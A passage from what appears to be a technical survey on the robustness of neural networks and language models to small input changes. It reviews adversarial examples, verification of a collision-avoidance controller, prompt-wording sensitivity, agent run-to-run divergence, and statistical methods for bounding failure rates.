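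The decision boundary is very close to the picture in one direction, but almost all random directions run nearly parallel to the boundary. A system can therefore pass any realistic number of noise tests even though a small change in the right direction would cross the boundary. Training on noisy pictures does little to fix this. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained deep networks on digits with two kinds of random noise, the networks' error rates on changes chosen to fool them were 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without the noise.

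*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security co-authored, tested two traffic-sign classifiers on everyday changes such as shadows or a tilted camera. These changes are neither random noise nor the worst case. The classifiers sorted photographs of German signs into 43 types with 99.0% and 97.4% accuracy. For each kind of change, the researchers counted how many of the signs a classifier had labelled correctly kept the correct label under every version of the change they tried.

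Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation and changes in brightness or hue. When every pixel could change independently by a small amount, the less accurate classifier kept about half of its labels and the more accurate one kept virtually none. This fits the high-dimensional sum, because the more accurate classifier used images of 299 × 299 pixels and the other used images of 32 × 32. The evidence is weak because the classifiers also differed in design and training.

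The good scores partly reflect the classifiers' training pictures, which included random rotations of up to 15 degrees and random colour changes. When the researchers made some parts of a sign brighter and others darker, as sunlight and shade do, both classifiers became much more fragile. A single sticker on the sign, a common sight in cities, often changed the predicted label. Combining changes also lowered the scores. One reported score was 94.7% for shifting the sign, 93.0% for resizing it and 85.5% for doing both. If the two kinds of failure had been independent, the combined score would have been about 88%.

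These were research models from 2021, and carmakers' own systems should do better, according to the study. Still, the result suggests that natural changes aren't necessarily harmless. A sticker is natural, but it changes many neighbouring pixels by a large amount in a coordinated way, so its effects may not cancel out as those of noise do.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) measure a network's response to noise alone, treating the network as a black box. They add Gaussian noise to each numerical input in proportion to how much that input normally varies, and leave categorical inputs such as a patient's gender unchanged. They repeat this many times to find a level that the network's average squared error stays below with 95% probability. They then raise the noise in small steps and plot how this level grows. Their test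 cases include networks that classify handwritten digits and small networks that diagnose heart disease and breast cancer.

They also define a version that compares the network's output on the noisy input with its output on the original input, instead of with the right answer. This is closer to the (ε, δ) condition, but it is an average over all test inputs. If one output in a thousand changes by 1 and the rest don't change, the average squared change is only 0.001. The average is useful for judging the effect of a sensor that adds a little random error to every reading, but it can't rule out that some patient's diagnosis depends on a rounding error.

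### A collision-avoidance controller

Controllers often have only a few inputs, which makes exhaustive checks more practical. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid other aircraft. The system's original design looked up each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers had trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, as a possible replacement for the table.

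Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both. It computes a score for each of five advisories: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the possible inputs form a continuous range.

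Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input within ε of a chosen one that leads to a different advisory. Each network has 300 hidden units, and each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. If we fix which units do which, the network is linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear inequalities, can determine whether such an input exists. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations. To avoid trying them all, Reluplex initially allows violations of the rule that links each unit's input to its output, then repairs them one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases only after repairing the same unit five times. If it rules out every case, no input within ε of the chosen one leads to a different advisory.

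Katz and colleagues ran this check on one network at five arbitrarily chosen inputs, limiting the input change to between 0.01 and 0.1 in the maximum norm. At three of the inputs, no change up to 0.1 altered the advisory. At the other two, no change up to 0.025 altered it, but the program found a change of at most 0.05 that did. Proving that no change within a limit would alter the advisory could take much longer than finding one that did. One proof for a limit of 0.1 took about four hours, while one of the changes that altered the advisory took 24 seconds to find.

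Five inputs to one network are too few to show how sensitive the system is overall. The limits are in the network's input units, so an engineer would have to convert them to metres, degrees and speeds before comparing them with sensor errors. Reluplex also rounds its calculations to save time, so its proofs are not strict mathematical guarantees. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

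The gap between random and worst-case changes should be smaller for a controller like this than for an image classifier. If each of the controller's five inputs moves up or down by ε, there are only 32 combinations of directions, so random tests soon find the worst one for a linear score. An image classifier with 150,528 inputs has far too many combinations for random tests to find the worst one. Random tests can still miss a small region of the controller's input space where the network behaves oddly.

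A changed advisory may still be correct, and how much the change matters depends on which advisories are involved. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. After ten seconds, switching from no action to a weak left turn changes the resulting heading by 15 degrees, while switching from strong left to strong right changes it by 60. The check counts both only as a different label. It also covers only a single decision, while in flight each turn changes the distance and angles that the network receives next.

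## How sensitive are language models to small changes of wording?

A language model reads a text, called a prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so one early difference can change the rest of the answer, even when the prompt is the same.

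### The same prompt twice

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks the next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, which should make answers repeatable, but in practice the same prompt often gets different answers.

Rounding can make a language model give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 both times, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up. A language model adds up long lists of numbers in every layer. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the order changes mainly because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The arithmetic routines split up their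 sums differently for different batch sizes, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names batch size as the largest cause. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change answers too.

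The server gives the same answer whenever the whole batch of requests is the same, so its output is still a function of its input. But that input includes other people's requests, which a user can't see.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the software picks when two are almost equally probable.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a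 smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

No answer made up more than 7.8% of the total, so at least 92% of pairs of runs differed somewhere. Even at temperature 0, therefore, a tester has to check whether rewording a prompt changes the answers more than repeating it does, as in the earlier example of the removed comma.

The effect of rewording on a benchmark score should also be compared with how much the score varies when the wording stays the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, studied coding agents, programs in which a language model takes actions such as opening a file or running a test. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on 500 software problems. The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs of the same configuration, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation.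 If a reworded prompt lowers such a score by 3 points in a single run, the new wording may not have caused the drop.

### Formatting, typing errors and paraphrases

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts. One format might label the parts "Passage:" and "Answer:" and separate them with two vertical bars, while another uses capitals and a line break. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they tried ten formats and calculated the spread, which is the best format's accuracy minus the worst format's.

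The median spread across prompt formats was 7.5 percentage points for models of the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Using larger models or adding more worked examples to the prompt did not remove the effect. Paraphrases could matter as much. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat.

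These models are now several generations old. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six models with downloadable weights. They altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests in four ways:

- word-level changes, such as typing errors and extra spaces
- padding, which puts quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt
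- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by the model GPT-4o

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
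| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |

Padding barely affects the two commercial models, but the smallest Llama loses more than a fifth of all answers to it. Every model loses between 6 and 10 points to typing errors and spacing changes, so size helps little against these. Overall, the larger Llama models are steadier than the small one, but the smallest Qwen is steadier than both the middle Qwen and GPT-5.

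GPT-5's figures may understate its robustness, because the test allowed it only minimal reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only a little, though, reducing its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Harmless changes can also add up. Applying two together lowered the Qwen 8B model's accuracy on one test by up to about 45%, and the result depended on the order.

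Romanou and colleagues also estimate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording rather than from some questions being harder. Suppose a model answers three questions, each worded ten ways, and gets one right every time, one wrong every time, and one right five times. The variance of these 30 results is 0.25. Differences between the questions' averages (1, 0 and 0.5) contribute 0.167, and differences between wordings of the same question contribute the other 0.083, a third of the total. In the experiment, wording's share was roughly half for most of the downloadable models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

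The share can be large even when the effect is small. A model that got every question right in 95% of wordings would have a share of 100%, because no question would be harder than another. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so the share includes any variation that would have appeared between runs of the same prompt, and they call it an upper bound for that reason.

Open-ended tasks have no single correct answer, but testers can still compare scores across different wordings. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to invent an alien creature and grades how novel it is. Mistral Large 4's average score ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across the original prompt and five rewordings, with ten responses to each rewording. Some of this variation may be an appropriate response to the wording, since one version adds the information that the creature "evolved" on its planet.

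Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these experiments for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They used GPT-4o to write five paraphrases of each task, then divided the success rate on the paraphrases by the success rate on the original instructions, capping the ratio at 1. An agent that solves 60% of the original tasks and 54% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.9.

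The latest models generally did only modestly better on this measure than earlier ones, and results varied widely between models. Reordering data fields or changing date formats, by contrast, had little effect on most of them. Paraphrases still matter for agents, which is a little surprising because they hardly affected most models in the multiple-choice tests. Longer tasks may give a small change in wording more chances to affect the result, or some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs, which the ratio does not remove.

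### Is the scoring at fault?

Some apparent failures are correct answers that the scoring program did not recognise. Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that such scoring errors account for much of the reported sensitivity to wording. They gave seven models questions from six tests, each in 12 prompt templates with different instructions and answer formats. They scored the answers twice, once with conventional methods and once with another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

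On a test of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under conventional scoring, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed options. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points when a language model judged the answers. The ranking of the four downloadable models was also much more stable with the language model as judge. Sclar and colleagues mainly used conventional scoring, so their largest spreads may be due as much to the scoring as to the models.

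But a steady average can hide many changed answers. Hua and colleagues asked people to grade the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The share of questions on which the grade was the same every time was:

| Test | Same grade under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
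| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |

On nearly half of the hardest science questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Human graders judged these answers, so a rigid scoring program can't have caused the disagreement. The answers themselves may have changed even more often, because two different wrong answers get the same grade. But the models answered each prompt only once, so an unknown part of the disagreement could have arisen without any change of template.

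Another objection is that paraphrases may change the question. Romanou and colleagues checked for this with a language model and, for the riskiest changes, with three expert annotators. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it. Paraphrases lowered performance less than other changes did for most of their models. Typing errors, which rarely alter the meaning, lowered the performance of every model. Changes in meaning therefore explain little of the loss in that experiment. They matter more for open-ended prompts like those in *AlienBench*, where any added detail may justify a different response.

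### Stability token by token

Accuracy shows whether answers stay right, but not how much a generated text changes. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines a measure that does. The model first writes an answer to the original prompt x. The tester then feeds this same answer to the model token by token, once after x and once after a reworded prompt x′, and records the probabilities for the next token each time. If pₜ and p′ₜ are the two sets of probabilities at token t, the output distance over an answer of T tokens is

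D_T(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σ D(pₜ, p′ₜ)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. The stability of a model f is then

R_stab(f) = average over prompts x of [1 − the largest D_T(x, x′) for any x′ within ε of x]

The part in brackets measures local robustness at a single prompt under the worst small rewording. The average extends this measure to the prompts the model usually receives.

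Under Maloyan's local-sensitivity lemma, an R_stab of 1 − δ means that the worst output distance averages δ, so at most a share δ/τ of prompts can have a worst distance above τ. For example, a model with a stability of 0.98 has δ = 0.02, so at most 10% of its prompts can have a worst distance above 0.2. Conversely, if the output distance D_T is never more than L times the distance between the prompts, and that distance is at most ε, then R_stab is at least 1 − Lε. With L = 0.01 per edited character and ε = 3 characters, R_stab is at least 0.97. Both results follow almost directly from the definition of R_stab, but they connect it to the Lipschitz condition.

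Feeding in the same answer both times keeps one changed token from affecting later comparisons, but it also leaves out how differences grow in practice. If a rewording completely changes one token of a 1,000-token answer, D_T is only 0.001, even if that token is a drug dose.

The measure is also hard to calculate because it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full, and a search through every small rewording. Maloyan's experiments mostly use the success rate of deliberate attacks instead, so they provide little evidence about the effects of harmless changes.

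### Random changes that push the same way

Random noise did little harm to the image classifiers because most of its effects cancelled out. But Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) found in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* that random changes to a prompt often shift a language model's internal values and scores in a consistent direction. They call the average shift the perturbation-induced bias.

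Suppose a model answers "yes" when a score is above zero. A clean question has a score of 1, and random typing errors lower it by 1.5 on average, give or take 0.3, so nearly every mistyped version gets a "no". Averaging the scores of many mistyped versions doesn't help, because the average is −0.5. Adding 1.5 to the score helps, but it would also change the answer to a clean question with a score of −1 from "no" to "yes", so it can harm the answers to clean prompts.

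In Zhou and colleagues' theory, the range within which a score stays with a given probability is the largest average change in the score plus a term proportional to the model's Lipschitz constant. A small enough constant would limit both terms, because an average change can't exceed the largest possible change. Their conclusion that lowering the constant cannot help much when the average change is large is therefore too strong, though it does hold for a model whose constant is already fixed and large.

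Their main method estimates the push separately for each prompt. It uses pairs of clean and altered prompts to fit a linear formula to the model's internal values, then subtracts the estimate from the final scores. The method needs access to the model's internals, but not retraining or the correct answers.

They tested three small models on classification tasks, with 200 examples per task and 200 random alterations of each example. Some alterations changed the format, and others changed the text, for example by adding typos or invisible characters. The table shows averages over tasks.

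| Model and change | Accuracy lost | Share of loss recovered | Effect on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B, format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B, format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

For format changes with Qwen, the method recovers almost all the lost accuracy with little downside. For text changes with Llama, it is worthwhile only if users make many typing errors. Recovery also varied widely between tasks, especially for format changes with Llama. The losses are not typical of all tasks, since Zhou and colleagues kept only tasks where the alterations lowered accuracy by more than 1%.

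The correction also increased the share of examples with a probabilistic certificate, which guarantees a correct answer for at least 90% of an example's random alterations. Under format changes, this share rose from 9.4% to 55.7% for Qwen and from 7.9% to 17.4% for Llama.

Zhou and colleagues found that, within each task, the models' internal values varied mainly along four or five directions. They suggest that the effects do not cancel as they do in images because random effects are less likely to offset one another in so few directions. Their evidence for longer answers is preliminary. On one set of school mathematics problems, text changes lowered Qwen's score by 34.3 percentage points. Correcting the values in an early layer reversed 69% of this drop, but the same correction in a late layer made the drop larger.

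### Agents that take many steps

An agent's early output becomes part of its later input. One different word in a search query may bring up a different page, which the agent then reasons from. But the difference may disappear, for example if both pages contain the fact the agent needs.

Imagine two runs of the same agent on the same task. At every step, there is a 2% chance that they part ways by choosing different actions. If they never come back together, the chance that they are apart after d steps is 1 − 0.98ᵈ. Now suppose instead that runs that are apart have a 20% chance at each step of returning to the same state, such as the same version of a file. If q is the chance that they are apart, it becomes

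q⁺ = 0.8q + 0.02(1 − q)

one step later.

| Steps | Apart, if runs never return | Apart, with a 20% chance of return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 8% |
| 50 | 64% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 9% |

Almost all long runs eventually diverge without correction, but correction makes the share of diverged runs level off at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.2), or about 9%, much as the satellite signal limited the vehicle's position error.

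Maloyan uses a formula like the one without return for a chain of d agents. If each agent fails with probability V, the whole chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ. The formula assumes that failures are independent, equally likely at every link and never corrected later. Maloyan calls it a coarse upper bound rather than a universal law.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs of their coding agents often diverged within the first few percent of the tokens and then tried different solutions. Their agent based on the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the problems on an average attempt. In five attempts, it solved 76.2% at least once but only 49.1% every time, so it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about 27% of the problems. For an agent based on a weaker model, DeepSWE-preview, this happened on about 37% of the problems.

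How early repeated runs of the same task diverge depends heavily on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran 100 tasks ten times each. A Llama model's runs had diverged by the second step on 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on tasks where its runs diverged early and 85.8% where they diverged late. Tasks with longer runs also showed more variation between runs. Neither finding proves that divergence causes errors, because hard tasks could cause both divergence and errors.

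Runs that take different steps can still reach the same result. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) reran 50 clinical tasks five times with identical inputs, in four set-ups. The sequence of steps differed between runs on 28 to 50 of the 50 tasks, depending on the set-up. Among tasks that led to a medical order, only 15% to 40% had runs that sent their orders to different endpoints (the software functions that receive them). But orders sent to the same endpoint can have different contents, so matching endpoints don't show that the patient would have received the same treatment.

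Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

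Such measurements are still few, and most repeat the same prompt rather than change it. *AgentDiff* (2026) compares different kinds of change. On school mathematics problems, rewriting the words that carry the meaning affected 0.38 more steps than changing only the presentation (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.87). There was no clear difference on harder mathematics problems or on questions that require several sources.

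## What can queries alone show about sensitivity?

Most of the experiments on language models treated the model as a black box, which is often the only way people outside the company that runs a system can study it. Queries can prove that a system is too sensitive, but they can almost never rule it out.

### One bad pair is enough

If two inputs are within ε of each other and their outputs are more than δ apart, the system is not globally robust, however many other tests it passes. The tester doesn't need to know which of the two outputs is right. (If the system randomises its answers, the outputs to compare are the two distributions of answers.)

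Passed tests prove much less. Suppose controller D gives the same commands as controller A except between 31.4141 m and 31.4149 m, where it commands full braking. A tester who tries every whole centimetre from 0 to 100 m makes 10,001 queries, and D passes them all. Yet D's command jumps by about 63 percentage points at each end of that interval.

Gupta and colleagues prove this in general. For any classifier that has passed a finite set of tests, we can change its outputs at two nearby untested inputs. The altered classifier would have given the same answers in every test, but it is not globally robust.

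The proof applies only when some inputs are untried. If D's sensor can report only whole centimetres, the 10,001 queries cover every possible input, and passing them is a proof, as with Parnas's panel of switches. Testing every input works only for very small input spaces. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) reports that even a small picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ neighbours.

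A deliberate search finds bad pairs far more efficiently than blind testing. But Mu and Lim point out that if a search runs out of steps without finding a harmful change, the tester learns nothing about whether one exists. The accuracies on RobustBench are therefore upper bounds, so a better search could lower the MeanSparse classifier's score.

### What a known Lipschitz constant adds

Passed tests would prove more if the tester could rule out narrow spikes like D's. A known Lipschitz constant does this.

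Suppose a system takes n numbers between 0 and 1 and returns one number, with a Lipschitz constant of K = 10 in the maximum norm. A tester wants to know the output everywhere to within 0.5. The output can change by more than 0.5 only if some input number changes by more than 0.5 / 10 = 0.05. The tester can therefore test every combination of the values 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, ..., 0.95 across the n dimensions, since every input is within 0.05 of one of these points. With 10 values per dimension, this takes 10ⁿ tests.

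Testing every combination of ten values per input takes 1,000 tests for a system with three inputs and 100,000 for one with five, like the collision-avoidance networks. A system that reads a 28 × 28 picture of a digit has 784 inputs and needs 10⁷⁸⁴ tests, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 10⁸⁰.

No other placement of the points would reduce the number of tests needed. Each test covers a box 0.1 wide, and it takes 10ⁿ such boxes to fill the space. With fewer tests, some input is more than 0.05 from every tested point, and the output could spike there by more than 0.5 without its slope ever exceeding 10.

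Where it is feasible to query every grid point, the results can also tighten the sensitivity bound. K = 10 alone guarantees that inputs 0.2 apart have outputs at most 2 apart. Suppose testing finds that grid points up to 0.3 apart never have outputs more than 0.1 apart. Each of the two inputs is within 0.05 of a grid point, so those grid points are at most 0.3 apart, and each input's output is within 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 of its grid point's output. The two inputs' outputs therefore differ by at most 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.1.

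But the tester has to get K from somewhere else, such as a calculation on the network's weights. Queries alone can't supply it.

### Can one test stand for many?

Testers of ordinary software group similar cases to avoid running huge numbers of tests. *Testing System Intelligence* (Sifakis, 2023) describes the assumptions behind this practice. Two test cases are equivalent if the property under test always has the same verdict for both, so a tester can try one case from each group. Results should also be reproducible, so two testers who choose different but equally good sets of cases should get similar scores.

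Adversarial examples break these assumptions. A person who judges the answers can't tell the original picture from the altered one, so both belong to the same group. But the classifier gets only one right, so the score depends on which picture the tester chose. Sifakis thinks testers could relax the requirement if researchers found statistical criteria for what causes adversarial examples and what makes them more common. Vaccine trials similarly get statistical evidence from a well-chosen sample without a detailed model of every patient's body.

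Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that AI testers still lack meaningful coverage criteria. A programmer can measure what share of a program's statements or branches the tests have run, which shows which parts are untested but doesn't prove that the program is free of faults. A tester can also count how many of a network's neurons the tests have activated, but this doesn't show how many safety-relevant situations the tests have covered.

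Another common practice is to test the hardest cases and assume that the system can handle easier ones. Sifakis reports that this assumption doesn't reliably hold for AI agents, and that a vehicle that can cross a complex intersection may still fail at a simpler one. Larger perturbations are not always harder either. Suppose a controller commands 40% braking everywhere except between 20 m and 20.1 m, where it commands 90%. Changing the distance reading from 19.9 m to 20.3 m leaves the command at 40%, but changing it only to 20.05 m raises the command to 90%.

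The lack of coverage criteria is a serious problem for pictures and text, but less so for a controller with few inputs and a known Lipschitz constant. There, a grid of test inputs serves as a coverage criterion because each test covers a box of known size.

Sifakis considers rigorous testing of language models almost impossible, partly because nobody can specify exactly which answers are correct. The (ε, δ) condition avoids this part of the problem by comparing two answers with each other. It still requires a way to measure the distance between texts, and someone has to choose the distribution from which prompts are randomly sampled.

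### Random tests without a failure

Testers who can't cover all inputs can still estimate how often the bound fails. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 pairs of nearby inputs at random and finds no violation. If the true violation rate were p, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

For p = 0.1% this probability is just under 5%, and for higher rates it is lower. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if n random tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n.

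This formula doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions or the size of the network. Testing 3,000 pairs gives the same limit for a photograph as for a distance reading, whereas the grid would need ten times as many points for every extra dimension. Random tests are good at finding common failures. Braking controller B violates the bound for 1 in 399 random nearby pairs, so testing 3,000 pairs would find at least one violation with 99.95% probability.

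*CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies as black boxes, warns against calculating such limits with the common textbook formula, the observed failure rate plus or minus about two standard errors. When there are no failures, this formula gives 0 ± 0, which would mean that failures never happen. *CORE-RL* instead uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the probabilities of each possible number of failures. Its actual confidence level is never lower than the stated one, even for small samples. For zero failures, the one-sided version is the calculation above.

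The tests must be independent, and the limit applies only to the distribution they came from. Three thousand pairs of successive video frames from one sunny drive are not 3,000 independent tests, and they provide no evidence about rain. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate of the risk when the distribution of perturbations is unknown.

An overall rate can also hide a few inputs at which the bound often fails. A tester can avoid this by estimating a separate rate for each input, but the resulting guarantee is hard to follow. For example, the tester might be 95% confident that at least 99% of photographs keep their label under at least 99.9% of random changes. Mu and Lim criticize such nested probabilities and the extra thresholds that someone has to choose and justify. They instead propose tower robustness, which uses hypothesis tests.

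Random tests are of little use when even very rare failures are unacceptable. Sifakis gives a failure rate of around 10⁻⁸ per hour as the standard for safety-critical systems. To show this rate with 95% confidence, one system would have to run for 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years, without a failure. A thousand copies running at once would still need 34 years.

### Finding rarer failures

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more runs than setting an upper limit on it. The relative error of an estimate is about 1/√m, where m is the number of failures found, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If one run in 100,000 fails, finding 100 failures takes about 10 million runs, the figure *SCARCE* (2026) gives.

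Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, reduced the computation needed by using multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 that breaks one very improbable event into a series of moderately improbable ones.

Suppose failure means that the label changes. The program makes 10,000 versions of a picture, each with a small random change, and calculates how close each is to failing by comparing the score of the original label with the highest score of any other. It keeps the 1,000 versions closest to failing and copies them until there are 10,000 again. It then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the copy further from failure than the furthest of those 1,000. It keeps the 1,000 closest to failing from the new 10,000 and repeats the process.

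Each round reaches a level that only a tenth of the previous group reached. If, after five such rounds, 3,000 of the 10,000 changes in the next group alter the label, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

The method works without access to the network's weights, but it needs its scores because a label alone doesn't show how close an input change came to changing the label.

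If failure is impossible, the rounds would never end, so the program stops and reports zero when its estimate falls below a chosen minimum. That zero means only that the program had found no failure by then. Any failure it does find is a real counterexample.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had specified 500 properties for this network, and exact methods had established that it could violate 172 of them. Plain sampling with 10 billion random inputs per property missed eight of the 172, while splitting found a violation of every one. Both methods correctly found no violations of the other 328. A typical run took about 3 seconds with splitting and 3 minutes with plain sampling.

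The method also worked on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling where failures were common enough to compare the two, and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour.

A failure rate can also reveal changes in robustness that a yes-or-no test would miss. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as it was trained to resist input changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its resistance to changes of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the training data.

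Splitting depends on near-failures leading to failures, so it would probably miss controller D's spike, because D's commands on either side of the spike show no sign of it. Webb and colleagues add that their measure may be unsuitable when someone is deliberately looking for a failure. In that case, the distance to the closest failure matters, even if random changes would almost never produce that failure.

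Later work has improved on the method, but often by using more than queries. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it as one of the earliest black-box estimators and note that later, more efficient ones need access to the network's internals. Another weakness is that many systems, including language models, have no obvious measure of how close an output came to failure. *SCARCE* uses embeddings to learn such a measure from data, so its estimates depend on how well the learned measure works.

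### Why sampled slopes are too low

A tester can find a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by measuring how much the output changes between many pairs of inputs and dividing each change by the distance between the inputs. None of these ratios can exceed the true constant, but the largest one found may fall below it, so this method can't provide the upper bound that a guarantee needs.

The estimate can be far too low. Braking controller C has a slope of 600 points per metre on a ramp only 0.1 m long, and a slope of zero everywhere else. If a tester measures the slope at 100 random distances between 0 and 100 m, there is a 90% chance that they all miss the ramp and the estimate is zero. Comparing readings half a metre apart is more likely to detect the 60-point drop, but the estimate is then at most 60 / 0.5 = 120 points per metre, a fifth of the true value.

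In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) consider underestimating sensitivity more serious than overestimating it, because an underestimate can hide dangerous sensitivity, while an overestimate causes false alarms. They add that a very loose upper bound causes so many false alarms that it is useless.

The best-known attempt to correct for missed slopes is CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018. It samples slopes around one input and estimates the steepest using extreme value theory, which infers the largest possible value from the largest values in a set of samples. It then uses that maximum to estimate how far the input can move before its label changes. For example, if the right label leads by 2 and CLEVER estimates that the lead changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, it treats the label as safe up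 to a distance of 0.5. If the true maximum is 10, the label is safe only up to 0.2.

CLEVER needs gradients, the exact slopes of the scores at a given input, and computing them normally requires access to the network's internals. Someone who sees only the scores can approximate a gradient by changing one input number at a time, but this takes more than 150,000 queries per gradient for a 224 × 224 colour picture.

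Estimates can be wrong even when they use gradients. Webb and colleagues cite a 2018 paper in which Goodfellow found that the distance CLEVER estimated to be safe was often larger than the distance to a known harmful change. Goodfellow attributed this to gradient masking, where the gradients don't show how much the output can change. The rounded version of controller A is an extreme case, because its slope is zero at almost every point even though its command falls in jumps. Zhou and colleagues cite Jordan and Dimakis, who found that CLEVER was inaccurate for some inputs even on small networks.

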